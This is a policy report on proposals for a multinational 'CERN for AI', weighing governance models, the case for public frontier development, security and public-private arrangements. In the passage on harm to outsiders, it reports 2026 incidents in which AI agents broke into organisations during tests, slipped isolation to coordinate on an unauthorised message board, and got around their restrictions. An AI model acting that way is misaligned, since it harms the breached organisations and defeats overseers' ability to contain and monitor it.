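# Government-involved and multi-site AI development: how a "CERN for AI" could work

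## What is meant by a CERN for AI

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed artificial intelligence project that several countries would pay for and govern together. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research near Geneva, where countries jointly fund and manage particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. Since 2017, politicians and researchers have used the phrase for plans as different as a laboratory that trains the world's most capable AI, a research institute for AI safety, and a chain of public data centres. Any such plan has to take into account that a handful of private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems.

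### How a frontier model comes about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to these systems: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". It adds a fourth input, the skilled people who use the other three.

To develop an AI model, engineers first choose the structure of a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights, and the text, images or other data it will learn from. During training, software feeds the data through the network, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training takes more computing than any other part of development and runs on thousands of specialised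 chips. Developers usually put those chips in one large data centre because the chips must keep exchanging results, which is less efficient over longer distances. Staff then refine the model with further examples and human ratings of its answers. Anyone who copies the finished weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

Running the finished model for users, which is called inference, also takes computing power because a popular system runs as many copies at once. A public project that planned computing power only for training would own a model that few people could use.

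Advances in AI do not depend on money alone. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from researchers who had roughly the same data and compute as their predecessors. Still, spending has grown quickly. To show what it costs to stay at the frontier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited a press report of a four-year, $5 billion plan at Anthropic, a leading American developer. Tom's Hardware (2026), using figures compiled by the Financial Times, put the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. That total covers everything the four companies build, and much of it will serve customers rather than train new models, but it shows the scale of the industry that a public project would operate alongside.

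According to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A group of governments could therefore reproduce an older model for a small part of its original cost. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what they want the model for.

### What CERN is, and where the comparison strains

CERN dates from 1954. Its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, is the most powerful particle accelerator in the world, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson. Sastry and colleagues group CERN with two other scientific megaprojects, the International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor. All three have fixed costs too high for any university and for some countries. For each, governments pooled their money, built one shared facility and opened it to researchers.

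All three have also kept rival countries working together. The Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with CERN from 1967, and Russia was an observer there from 1991 until 2022. The United States, China and Russia are among ITER's seven funders. This record is a large part of why a CERN for AI appeals to people who worry about an AI race between great powers.

The cost argument applies fairly well to AI, because a large computing cluster is expensive, many groups could use it, and governments could share the bill. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Companies don't sell the particles CERN studies, and no industry was competing with CERN to use its results. Private companies already lead in AI. They own the big clusters, employ many of the people a public project would need to hire, and earn money from the product.

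Advanced AI also has military value, and Ho and colleagues call it "dual-use". A system that helps chemists find drugs may help someone else find poisons, and one that repairs software may be good at breaking into it. CERN loses nothing by publishing its findings, but a frontier AI project that published its weights would give everyone the model, including its members' adversaries. So the open sharing of results, a large part of why people admire CERN, would be the hardest feature to copy.

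An accelerator can serve physicists for decades, while AI chips lose value as better ones come out. Sastry and colleagues raise this as a drawback of a government chip reserve, and it applies equally to a shared cluster. Countries that paid for one cluster would soon have to decide whether to pay for the next.

### How the phrase spread

GCSP, a centre for security policy in Geneva, traces the first public use of the idea to Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in June 2017. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported his proposal. He thought the field was stuck, and too small and scattered to recover on its own. He was not warning that AI was about to become too powerful for private hands. In the remarks that opened TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), he said strong AI was much further off than many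 believed.

Marcus set out the argument in The New York Times the following month. He envied high-energy physics its thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and habit of sharing results with the world. AI had nothing comparable, and even OpenAI, with about 50 staff, seemed tiny to him. He doubted both existing ways of paying for AI research, small university laboratories and much larger company ones. *Gary Marx*, a post on Picciano's blog that misspelt Marcus's name, excerpted that passage a day later. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good.

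Companies have since built machines that read fairly well, working at a scale far larger than CERN's. The 2017 case rested partly on AI research being too small, which is no longer true. The question of ownership remains, namely whether such a technology should be, in Marcus's words, "the property of a privileged few".

European researchers took up the idea in 2018 in two open letters, which Stix (2021) describes in a survey of the EU's AI policy. Supporters of ELLIS, the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems, argued that good research centres were scattered across the member states and that Europe should connect them in a cross-national laboratory funded by the participating countries. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, wanted a distributed confederation covering all of AI, with an emphasis on trustworthy and socially useful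 systems; its letter drew more than 1,900 supporters. The two groups later agreed to press together for shared infrastructure, including computing "at Google scale". They feared that Europe would lose its researchers and its competitiveness, a regional concern that differs from Marcus's aim of a global public good.

In the July 2024 political guidelines for her second term, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources the way CERN does. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 she said, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva." Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* connected the remark with her announcement of €200 billion in AI investment and with plans for "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres). By then "CERN for AI" covered something close to industrial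 policy, because the European plan, as Swissinfo noted, would go beyond CERN's fundamental research into innovation and the production of technology.

### Four kinds of institution

In 2023, Ho and colleagues were more careful than most to separate the jobs that an international body might do. They described four models.

A **Commission on Frontier AI** would assess the evidence on opportunities and risks and try to build agreement among experts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, much like the International Civil Aviation Organization. Both would write reports and rules rather than build AI.

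A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would be an international public-private partnership, a long-term arrangement in which governments and companies share costs and control. It would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it, especially to societies that commercial developers serve poorly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative might likewise contract with existing developers and never train a frontier model of its own. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that access to its technology could be a reward for countries that accept common safety rules.

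An **AI Safety Project** would bring together leading researchers and strong engineers, and give them large amounts of compute and access to companies' models, to work on making advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. It is the one of the four modelled on CERN and ITER.

In the most careful early taxonomy, by Ho and colleagues, the institution that resembles CERN studies frontier models but does not necessarily build them. The one that might build them, the Collaborative, resembles a vaccine fund. Much later writing does not distinguish between the two. Ho and colleagues expected some merging, and thought a well-funded Collaborative could easily become a leading safety project too.

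"International Institutions for Advanced AI" raises doubts about both the Collaborative and the Safety Project. Lack of access to the technology may not be the main obstacle for the poorer countries the Collaborative is meant to help, which would also need training, infrastructure and local businesses able to use it. Spreading powerful general-purpose systems may also spread their dangerous uses. The Safety Project would depend on companies opening their most valuable assets to outsiders who could copy them. It might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the risky systems, where they are arguably most useful, though joint appointments could reduce this problem. How much access researchers need depends on their work. They can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it queries, but they need the weights to study its inner workings, though perhaps those of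 an older and less sensitive model would do.

### Three possible aims

Sastry and colleagues classify proposals for a CERN for AI by purpose. In the most general version they describe, it could just provide computing resources for any large research project. They also distinguish three more specific aims.

A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models and try to do so safely and for broadly shared benefit. This version is the most expensive because it has to keep up with the leading companies to achieve its purpose.

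A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. It might need much less compute than a project that builds frontier models. Specialised systems have achieved impressive results in some domains with a fraction of the compute that frontier models use, and the project could buy general-purpose AI from a company when needed.

A "CERN for AI Safety" would try to improve the understanding and control of AI systems. Researchers who want to make frontier models safe need frontier models to work on, so the project could cost more than it first appears to, even though the research need not involve the largest training runs. Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that a CERN-like body studying frontier models would require privileged access to industry's models. If the companies refuse, or if governments would rather not depend on them,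 the project must train its own, which would make it a frontier AI developer with a safety mission.

The best-known European proposal more or less follows that path. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, makes trustworthy AI the core mission and argues that the EU cannot count on foreign companies to solve the problem. It accordingly asks for "competitive compute" and €35 billion over three years. (It is also, despite the name, not especially like CERN in its organisation. The Centre for Future Generations started from the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency known for backing risky, ambitious projects.)

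### How public, how international, how spread out

People who agree on the aim of a "CERN for AI" may picture different institutions. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, nearly gave up the term for this reason. The open choices in his *My recent lecture at Berkeley* include how far the project would build on private industry and whether it would absorb existing AI development or run alongside it. He found the rival label, a "Manhattan Project for AI", no clearer.

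Asking three separate questions clears up much of the confusion about what a "CERN for AI" means: how public the project is (who funds it, owns its results and directs it), how many countries share in those decisions, and how many sites house its staff and computers. CERN is public and international, and its large accelerators are in one place. Other projects combine these features differently.

| Example | How public | How international | How spread out |
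|---|---|---|---|
| A private laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Investors and customers pay; the company decides | A company under one country's law, with customers abroad | Offices and data centres in several places |
| A national "Manhattan Project for AI" | One government pays and commands, probably through contractors | One country, perhaps with close allies | One campus or several guarded sites |
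| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership | Mixed: public money with a large industry share | The EU and 25 countries on Stix's list | Office in Luxembourg, machines in several countries |
| The Centre for Future Generations' proposal | EU money, with company partnerships | EU-led, with outside partners welcome | Hubs for talent and for compute |

Only the private laboratory and EuroHPC exist. EuroHPC shows that European governments can buy large computers together, though its aim was to serve scientific and industrial users rather than to train a frontier model. Stix puts EuroHPC's early budget at about €1 billion, including more than €400 million of private money.

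The columns vary independently. The original Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, was a national project with highly centralised command, yet its main work was done at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, which are far apart. A project run by a dozen governments could likewise be housed in one building.

In the rest of this report, a "multi-site project" means a single organisation or programme with staff and computers in several places. CLAIRE called for something looser, a confederation of laboratories that coordinate but answer to their own institutions. GCSP mentions a third possibility, a common fund that pays for work elsewhere and runs no laboratory.

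The term "international" is also ambiguous, because a project can include many countries and still exclude an obvious partner. Swissinfo asked the European Commission what role Switzerland, where CERN is based, would have in Europe's CERN for AI. A spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

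## Whether governments should help build frontier AI

The case for government involvement usually starts from the worry that a few companies make decisions that affect everybody. The recommendations that follow vary widely. A government can oversee frontier AI by writing rules, inspecting the companies and punishing breaches, while the companies keep building. It can help build frontier AI as a funder, owner, supplier or director. Or it can build it with other governments in an international project. An argument that shows oversight is needed may not support the other two options, and advocates of a CERN for AI often move from one option to another without giving a reason.

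*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes four options: national regulation, an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Only the partnership would involve governments in developing AI.

### Harm to people outside the company

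Brundage first argues on moral grounds that AI that far outperforms humans would put everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to its development. A company seeking profit, or a government pursuing its national interest, has little reason to give full weight to risks that other people bear. He concludes that the most dangerous AI should be developed through a cooperative arrangement accountable to all of humanity, and that the people who bear the risk should share in the benefits.

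Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. AI produced clear examples in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had traded messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests. RAND (2026) thinks damaging incidents may become a permanent feature of a world full of AI agents. A country's net gain from AI would then be the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

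All this supports oversight most directly. Governments usually deal with an externality by making whoever causes the harm pay for it or take precautions, as they do for chemical plants and medicines without running the factories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. If so, oversight looks unusually practical for frontier AI. Frontier developers need huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of the best chips, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Each of the goods whose export the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Oversight would be harder if better algorithms came to matter more than computing power.

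So regulation and audits may be enough, and that objection to public AI projects is strongest here. The Centre for Future Generations replies that the EU can't rely on regulation alone because nobody has yet solved the scientific problem of making frontier AI safe and reliable. This reply has some merit, since a regulator can block the release of a model that fails a test but can't make a company use a safety method that nobody has invented.

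*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the opposite premise, that the main bottleneck is enforcement and political will. It calls for a treaty with binding "red lines" now and an inspection body like the IAEA next. The dispute is partly a factual one about whether developers mostly lack good methods or mostly lack anyone who makes them use the methods they have. There is some evidence of both problems in the incidents of 2026. The agents did things that their developers had not authorised, and nobody has a dependable way to rule that out. But a competent inspector might catch a mistake like a badly configured test.

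Even if the Centre for Future Generations is right about the science, that only shows that governments should pay for safety research. Chatham House lists things that profit-driven companies may undersupply, such as benchmarks for robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. A public institute could produce all of them without training a frontier model. Frazier compared subnational, national and international bodies for research into AI risk and concluded that an international one would be best. That is a reason to build an international safety institute, which would be much smaller than an international developer.

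The United States has not yet tried compulsory audits. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and NDTV Profit noted that no court could enforce it. The companies now accept outside auditors in principle, but any of them may walk away. The accord does not prove that audits with legal force would fail.

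Governments may also be unable to regulate AI fast enough. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because technical progress outpaces the policy cycle and private firms do most of the frontier work. It suggests that business and civil society could fill some of the gaps. But a government that is slow to regulate AI would presumably also be slow to build it, so this is an odd reason to prefer a public developer to a regulator.

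### Competition and the value of a lead

Brundage's main practical argument for combining the leading AI efforts into one is that it could give developers time to learn how to control much more capable AI. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and finding out will take a while. Several companies have similar capabilities, so any one that stops to work on the problem may fall behind. A project far ahead of the rest could stop without losing its lead.

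A project twelve months ahead can spend up to twelve months on a safety problem before a rival catches up, while a company two months ahead has only two. A very large lead would also remove a small rival's reason to cut corners, because the rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety. Brundage accepts that the time a lead provides runs out at some point, depending on how many developers remain outside the project and how good they are.

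Brundage adds that people who are good at safety and security work for many different organisations, so the best security engineer helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. He compares this to a world in which each builder has to put up a building alone because builders aren't allowed to team up or don't trust each other.

Under his plan, members would first develop secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine computing power and trade secrets to train far more capable systems only after completing these steps. Finally, they would spread the benefits, for instance through remote access or weaker versions of the models. He thinks that if the members pooled their advances before the security work was done, reckless outsiders would probably steal them.

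A merger would give its members the option of going slowly, but it could also go faster than any company could alone, a tension Brundage partly acknowledges. He expects progress to speed up once the members combine their resources, since each company holds much less than half of the relevant compute and knows things the others don't. He calls this the most dangerous stage of the plan. Whether the merged project speeds up or slows down depends on who runs it and under what rules.

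Some people inside the race describe it much as he does. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He answered, "I think so." According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he then described an "international CERN equivalent" in which the best researchers would work together, with scientific rigour, on the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology was for. He also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

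Hassabis was describing how the existing leaders might finish the work together if nearly everyone agreed, which falls well short of endorsing a public AI laboratory. Robert Wright, whose newsletter the post quotes, remarked that this was easy to say because nobody expects the other companies to agree soon.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly warned in a Davos session, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, that humanity can address the risks if it works together, but not if everybody races too fast for guardrails. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers would both rather pause together than race, but whatever the other does, each keeps more customers and staff by carrying on, so neither pauses. The sums at stake are large. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root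 for?* reported that OpenAI's revenue tripled to $20 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's, about half that size, grew tenfold.

Later in 2026, two companies each slowed down to some degree on their own, which the prisoner's dilemma implies no company will do. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a planned release.

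So competition doesn't make caution impossible, but it's less clear from these pauses that companies can manage without outside help. OpenAI paused after its agents had already misbehaved, and each company chose for itself how long to stop and what to leave running. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to halt development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That policy is very close to Brundage's premise.

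Customers may instead push companies toward safety. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, argues that demand for safe and secure AI could rise or fall depending on how companies try to make money. A bank that buys an AI agent to move funds will presumably care whether the agent stays within its instructions. But the bank cares about its own losses and has no particular reason to pay to protect strangers.

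Brundage's reasoning depends on the leading companies joining, because a separate government laboratory would add to the competition the project is meant to reduce. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that pausing development and merging the leading companies would help but is unrealistic, and that the politically realistic version is a new laboratory that tries to catch up and does little for safety. The post argues that merging companies is much harder than founding an institution, and cites the fairly smooth creation of the EU's AI Office. Brundage answers that the collaboration could start with a few companies and countries and still achieve a good deal on security and safety. That seems plausible for the early stages of his plan, but it would not produce the commanding lead that the rest of the plan needs.

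A law that binds all the competitors would also free them from the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slowed down would no longer lose ground to the others. Even a voluntary slowdown might require government action, since Brundage suspects that some forms of cooperation between companies would need special permission under antitrust law. According to the LessWrong post, three company leaders called for oversight at the India AI Impact Summit. Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman both called for a body modelled on the IAEA, and Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. National law can't bind a foreign rival, however, so the competition argument does support either common international rules or a merged international project.

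### State help with security

The most capable would-be thieves of model weights work for governments. A company defending itself against a foreign intelligence service will probably need its own government's help. Governments should therefore take some part in frontier AI, though this argument doesn't establish what part.

Brundage argues that companies struggle to secure frontier AI alone. The largest AI data centres are not physically isolated from outside networks, and the secure centres that governments run are presumably much smaller. Some chips have protected areas that make theft harder, but a full-sized model doesn't fit into them. Many companies would like better protection, but none has much leverage over Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, while its chips are in such high demand. Brundage suggests that governments could require or subsidise more secure chips and help design large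 secure facilities. They could also have their own experts, such as those at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, test these facilities by attacking them.

None of this requires public ownership. A state can test a private data centre's security, as it can inspect the locks on a private explosives store. Brundage himself wants governments and companies to build up this capacity urgently, whether or not a CERN for AI is built. The July break-in also showed that a developer has to contain its own AI agents as well as keep intruders out, and an intelligence agency's experience may be less useful for containment.

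Security is a weak argument for an international project and may be an argument against one. Each additional member brings more people with access and another government that spies might penetrate. Brundage would start with the United States and then bring in the rest of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Limiting membership to a few countries that already share secrets would help security, but it would conflict with the moral argument that a project that could harm outsiders should answer to everyone.

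Government involvement also raises a worry about militarisation, because the officials best able to protect a model often have military uses for it. Brundage writes of a fine line between government help that serves widely shared goals and capture by the national security state. He would keep his project civilian, but he lists military use among the things he is most unsure about and allows that the project might include defensive military work. His best reply to the worry is that the project has to protect its weights but can be open about most other things. Outsiders could then see what it was doing, and rival powers would have less reason to assume the worst. How much this reassured them would depend on what they could check.

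### Dependency or weakness

While the arguments so far concern global dangers, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a case from the national interest of what it calls "bridge powers", countries that have real AI talent and infrastructure but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

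Abecassis and colleagues assume that economies, public services and armed forces will come to rely on frontier AI. A country that can't build such systems then has two options. It can use American or Chinese models and become dependent on the supplier, which could copy sensitive data that passes through the model, raise the price, or restrict or cut off the service. The supplier's design choices would also shape everything built on the model. Or the country can hold back and become weak as others pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations. The gap might widen quickly if AI speeds up its own development. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that bridge powers should build frontier models together. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes the same complaint for Europe, whose scientists work throughout the American AI industry while Europe itself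 relies on systems from elsewhere.

How serious the dilemma is depends on how easily countries can replace their suppliers. Many countries buy airliners and medicines abroad without feeling they have lost sovereignty, partly because they can switch. Abecassis and colleagues argue that frontier AI, by contrast, tends towards natural monopoly, because training costs are enormous and serving one more customer is cheap. They also point out that private firms may be able to change supplier, but citizens can't opt out of the tax office or the health service, so a government that runs these on foreign AI makes everybody dependent on it.

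They compare four ways for a bridge power to get frontier AI, in a table adapted from the Public AI Network's proposal for an "Airbus for AI". This is a condensed version:

| Strategy | Would it be competitive? | Would it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No; the supplier can deny service or change the licence | Low initial cost, high continuing dependency |
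| Adopt open models | No; more than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly; some foreign dependency remains | Low direct cost |
| Support national champions | Behind the frontier, with fragmented efforts | Partly; may need significant foreign ownership | Expensive for each country, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Multinational partnership | Achievable with pooled resources and well-chosen technical bets | Yes, through collective governance and guaranteed access | Shared costs and economies of scale |

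The partnership is the only one of the four strategies with no drawback in any column, but it is also the only one that doesn't exist. The other three entries include faults seen in strategies that countries already follow, while the partnership's entry describes what its supporters hope for. A fair entry might mention that governments can disagree, that a partnership formed late could also end up behind the frontier, and that a member would depend on its partners. Abecassis and colleagues do discuss slow decision-making elsewhere and recommend a streamlined structure to avoid it.

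Their evidence on talent needs similar care. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, they count 87 who come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. That would include someone who grew up in France and has spent twenty years in California. The figure therefore shows how many researchers have a connection that a project could appeal to, but it is weak evidence of how many would move.

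The row on open models in the Blueprint's table poses the biggest problem for the partnership. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government can run it on its own computers and no supplier can switch it off. The table puts these models more than six months behind closed ones, but the Blueprint's text says that some now nearly match the frontier in certain capabilities after three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. A model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for translating documents or answering letters, so the dilemma is much less serious for those tasks.

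Abecassis and colleagues reply that some open models come with restrictive licences; Meta's Llama, for instance, bars most military uses. They add that users who stay a few months behind lose out throughout the economy and earn none of the profits that fund the next generation of models. Their strongest reply is that if open models become good enough to help someone build a weapon, security agencies in the leading countries will press developers to stop releasing them, which would cut off countries that had relied on them. A government can keep any model it has already downloaded, but that model will become outdated, and there may be no newer one to replace it.

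The case for a partnership is therefore partly a case for insurance, and the value of that insurance depends on how open advanced models will be. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* takes this approach to cooperation between America and Europe. It builds four scenarios from two uncertainties (how open advanced models will be and where in the industry value will arise) and examines which partnerships would be worthwhile in each. A country that expected open models to remain available might reasonably invest in data centres to run them.

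A partnership would not end dependency either. Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-made chips. Depending on imported chips is milder than depending on an online service, because a supplier can stop the service overnight, but a country keeps the chips it has bought even if the next shipment doesn't come. Washington would still have a good deal of influence over a project meant to secure independence from it.

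Unlike the other arguments, this one supports helping to build frontier AI, and for most countries it supports doing so with other countries, since Abecassis and colleagues doubt that a single bridge power could sustain the cost. The argument gives the United States and China no reason to join. It also conflicts with Brundage's argument for having fewer frontier developers, ideally one, so that the leader can go slowly. The Blueprint would add a developer that aims to reach the frontier and then keep up with it or overtake it.

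Abecassis and colleagues partly answer the objection that their proposed partnership would intensify the race. It would not have to pursue quarterly profits or market share, and it could concentrate on trustworthy systems, so other developers would have to behave better to keep their researchers. But a country that joined to avoid falling behind is unlikely to welcome a decision to fall behind for the sake of safety. The partnership is also not clearly civilian. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members, which a rival government would be bound to notice.

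Slow governments are a bigger problem for this argument than for any other, because the Blueprint itself says that the window for joining the frontier is closing. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* gives the timeline for the original CERN. Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949, and the twelve founding states needed almost four and a half years to negotiate and ratify the convention. Counting back that long from October 2026 gives spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Construction may well take less time than the diplomacy. Chatham House points out that the Large Hadron Collider took about a decade to design and build, while a data centre is modular and can grow by adding chips.

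### What a public developer would be up against

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts for the institutions that people call a CERN for AI, and proposes comparing their value using Michael Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy.

Porter devised the five forces framework to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. Where they are strong, a firm keeps little of the value it creates. RAND uses the framework to find out which concepts might deliver the most value and what coordination and implementation problems stand in the way. To apply it, a proposer must at least say who would want the organisation's product and where else they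 could get it.

If the exercise is applied to a public frontier developer, buyers are the only favourable force, and only if member governments commit to using its models in their own services. Its rivals would have more money and a head start. Its suppliers would have strong bargaining power, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms. Open-weight models would be a cheap substitute for much of what it made. The cost of training would keep most newcomers out, but that wouldn't help the public developer until it had caught up with the established firms.

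The case for a safety institute is stronger, because few organisations compete to supply free auditing tools and a testing body does not have to beat the models it tests. But it would depend on companies for access to the systems it needs to study. Chatham House points to aerospace as a possible model, since safety rules there oblige firms to share information. Such rules would again have to come from regulators, because a public laboratory can't impose them itself.

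However, Porter's tool measures value to the organisation, and governments sometimes build things that no firm would find worthwhile. A country might accept a mediocre public model so that it never has to ask permission to use AI. If so, it should state that reason openly and judge the project as it would a strategic reserve.

### Who has the right to decide

The remaining argument is about legitimacy. Frontier developers decide how much risk to take with other people's lives and how systems used by millions will behave. People seriously affected by a decision should have some say in it, but a company's board answers to investors. So some public body should make these decisions, or at least be able to overrule them.

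Brundage's example of such a decision is whether society should accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of AI capability. Engineers can help estimate the chance, but they can't determine through engineering alone whether the risk is worth taking. He suggests asking governments and the public about acceptable risk and the rules that govern the AI's behaviour, and perhaps choosing some decision-makers at random so that they have no stake beyond humanity's survival. Chatham House similarly suggests that a representative sample of humanity could help define what AI safety should cover. Hassabis seems to have meant something similar when he asked for the involvement of "all of society".

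Anyone who finds this convincing should want public control over certain decisions, which doesn't require public employees to train the model. A parliament can set a limit on risk and make private companies keep to it. A government laboratory that made the same decisions in secret would have less legitimacy than a company under an open and effective law. Brundage makes a related distinction between where AI capabilities are located and who has power over them, because he recognises that a single project could concentrate power dangerously if its members designed it badly.

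Legitimacy also takes time, because wide consultation is slow, yet the case for a public developer often rests on urgency. A project might handle this by consulting widely only on a few large decisions, such as whether to train a much more capable system, and leaving the rest to its managers.

An international project is hard to make accountable to the public because it would affect everyone. The Blueprint's partnership would answer to the governments that joined it. People in other countries would have no more say over the partnership's models than over OpenAI's, although the partnership might be more willing to share its models. An international agreement on rules could include those countries' governments without requiring them to pay for a data centre.

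## How governments and companies share money, ownership and control

A government that wants to help build frontier AI has to agree on terms with the companies that already build it. These terms range from a public agency giving a researcher some hours on someone else's computer to the state owning the whole laboratory.

Arrangements between governments and companies differ in who owns the chips, who pays if the project costs more than planned, who chooses the users, and who can stop a training run. The table shows the usual terms of each arrangement, ordered from least to most public control.

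| Arrangement | Who owns the chips? | Who pays for overruns? | Who chooses the users? | Who can stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of computing time | The company or public centre that runs the computer | The owner of the computer | The agency, for the hours it grants | The user or the operator; the agency can end the grant |
| Government as anchor customer | The company | The company, if the price is fixed in advance | The government for the hours it buys, the company for the rest | The user or the company; the government only for its own work |
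| Joint venture or public shareholding | The jointly owned company | That company, and so its shareholders | The management, under the board | The management or board; the government if it has enough votes or a veto |
| Public facility run by a contractor | The government | Usually the government | The government sets the rules and the contractor applies them | The contractor day to day; the government by instruction |
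| Full public ownership | The government | The government | The government | The government |

A contract can change most of these answers. A government can also stop a training run if the law allows it, no matter who owns the chips, so the last column covers only the powers that come with the deal.

### Grants of computing time and data

In the simplest arrangement, a public agency pays for computing time, or persuades a company to donate it, and awards it to researchers and small firms that apply. The agency chooses the projects but doesn't own the results. If it later objects to a project, it can do little more than end the grant.

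The American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to give researchers computing power and data. A year later the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot, which relied on contributions from other federal agencies and from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Companies have a commercial reason to donate computing time, because it introduces future customers to their products. But a programme that runs on donations can't plan much beyond what the donors offer.

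The European version is more public. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU's supercomputing partnership, oversees 19 "AI Factories", which are centres built around public supercomputers, and 13 smaller "Antennas". They offer free support to start-ups and other small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU and national governments each provide half the funding, so the public sector owns the machines and provides computing time on them for free.

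A public body can contribute data instead. On 15 October 2026 CERN itself and the French AI company Mistral announced a long-term partnership to build a model for scientific discovery. CNA reported that CERN holds about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data from the Large Hadron Collider. The planned model, Flare, would work on the same principle as a chatbot's language model but learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text. It should replace some of the specialised programs physicists now use to identify particles.

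CERN's arrangement with Mistral shows that a public body can have something valuable that a company can't easily get elsewhere. It isn't a CERN for AI, since no group of governments would fund or run a frontier laboratory under this arrangement. CERN therefore has the most bargaining power before it hands anything over. So far they have signed only a statement of intent and disclosed no budget or timetable. A full contract would need to settle who owns Flare's weights, whether Mistral may use what it learns in commercial products, and whether other developers can have the data on the same terms. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the work would serve the whole physics community "and be shared".

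### The EU as anchor customer

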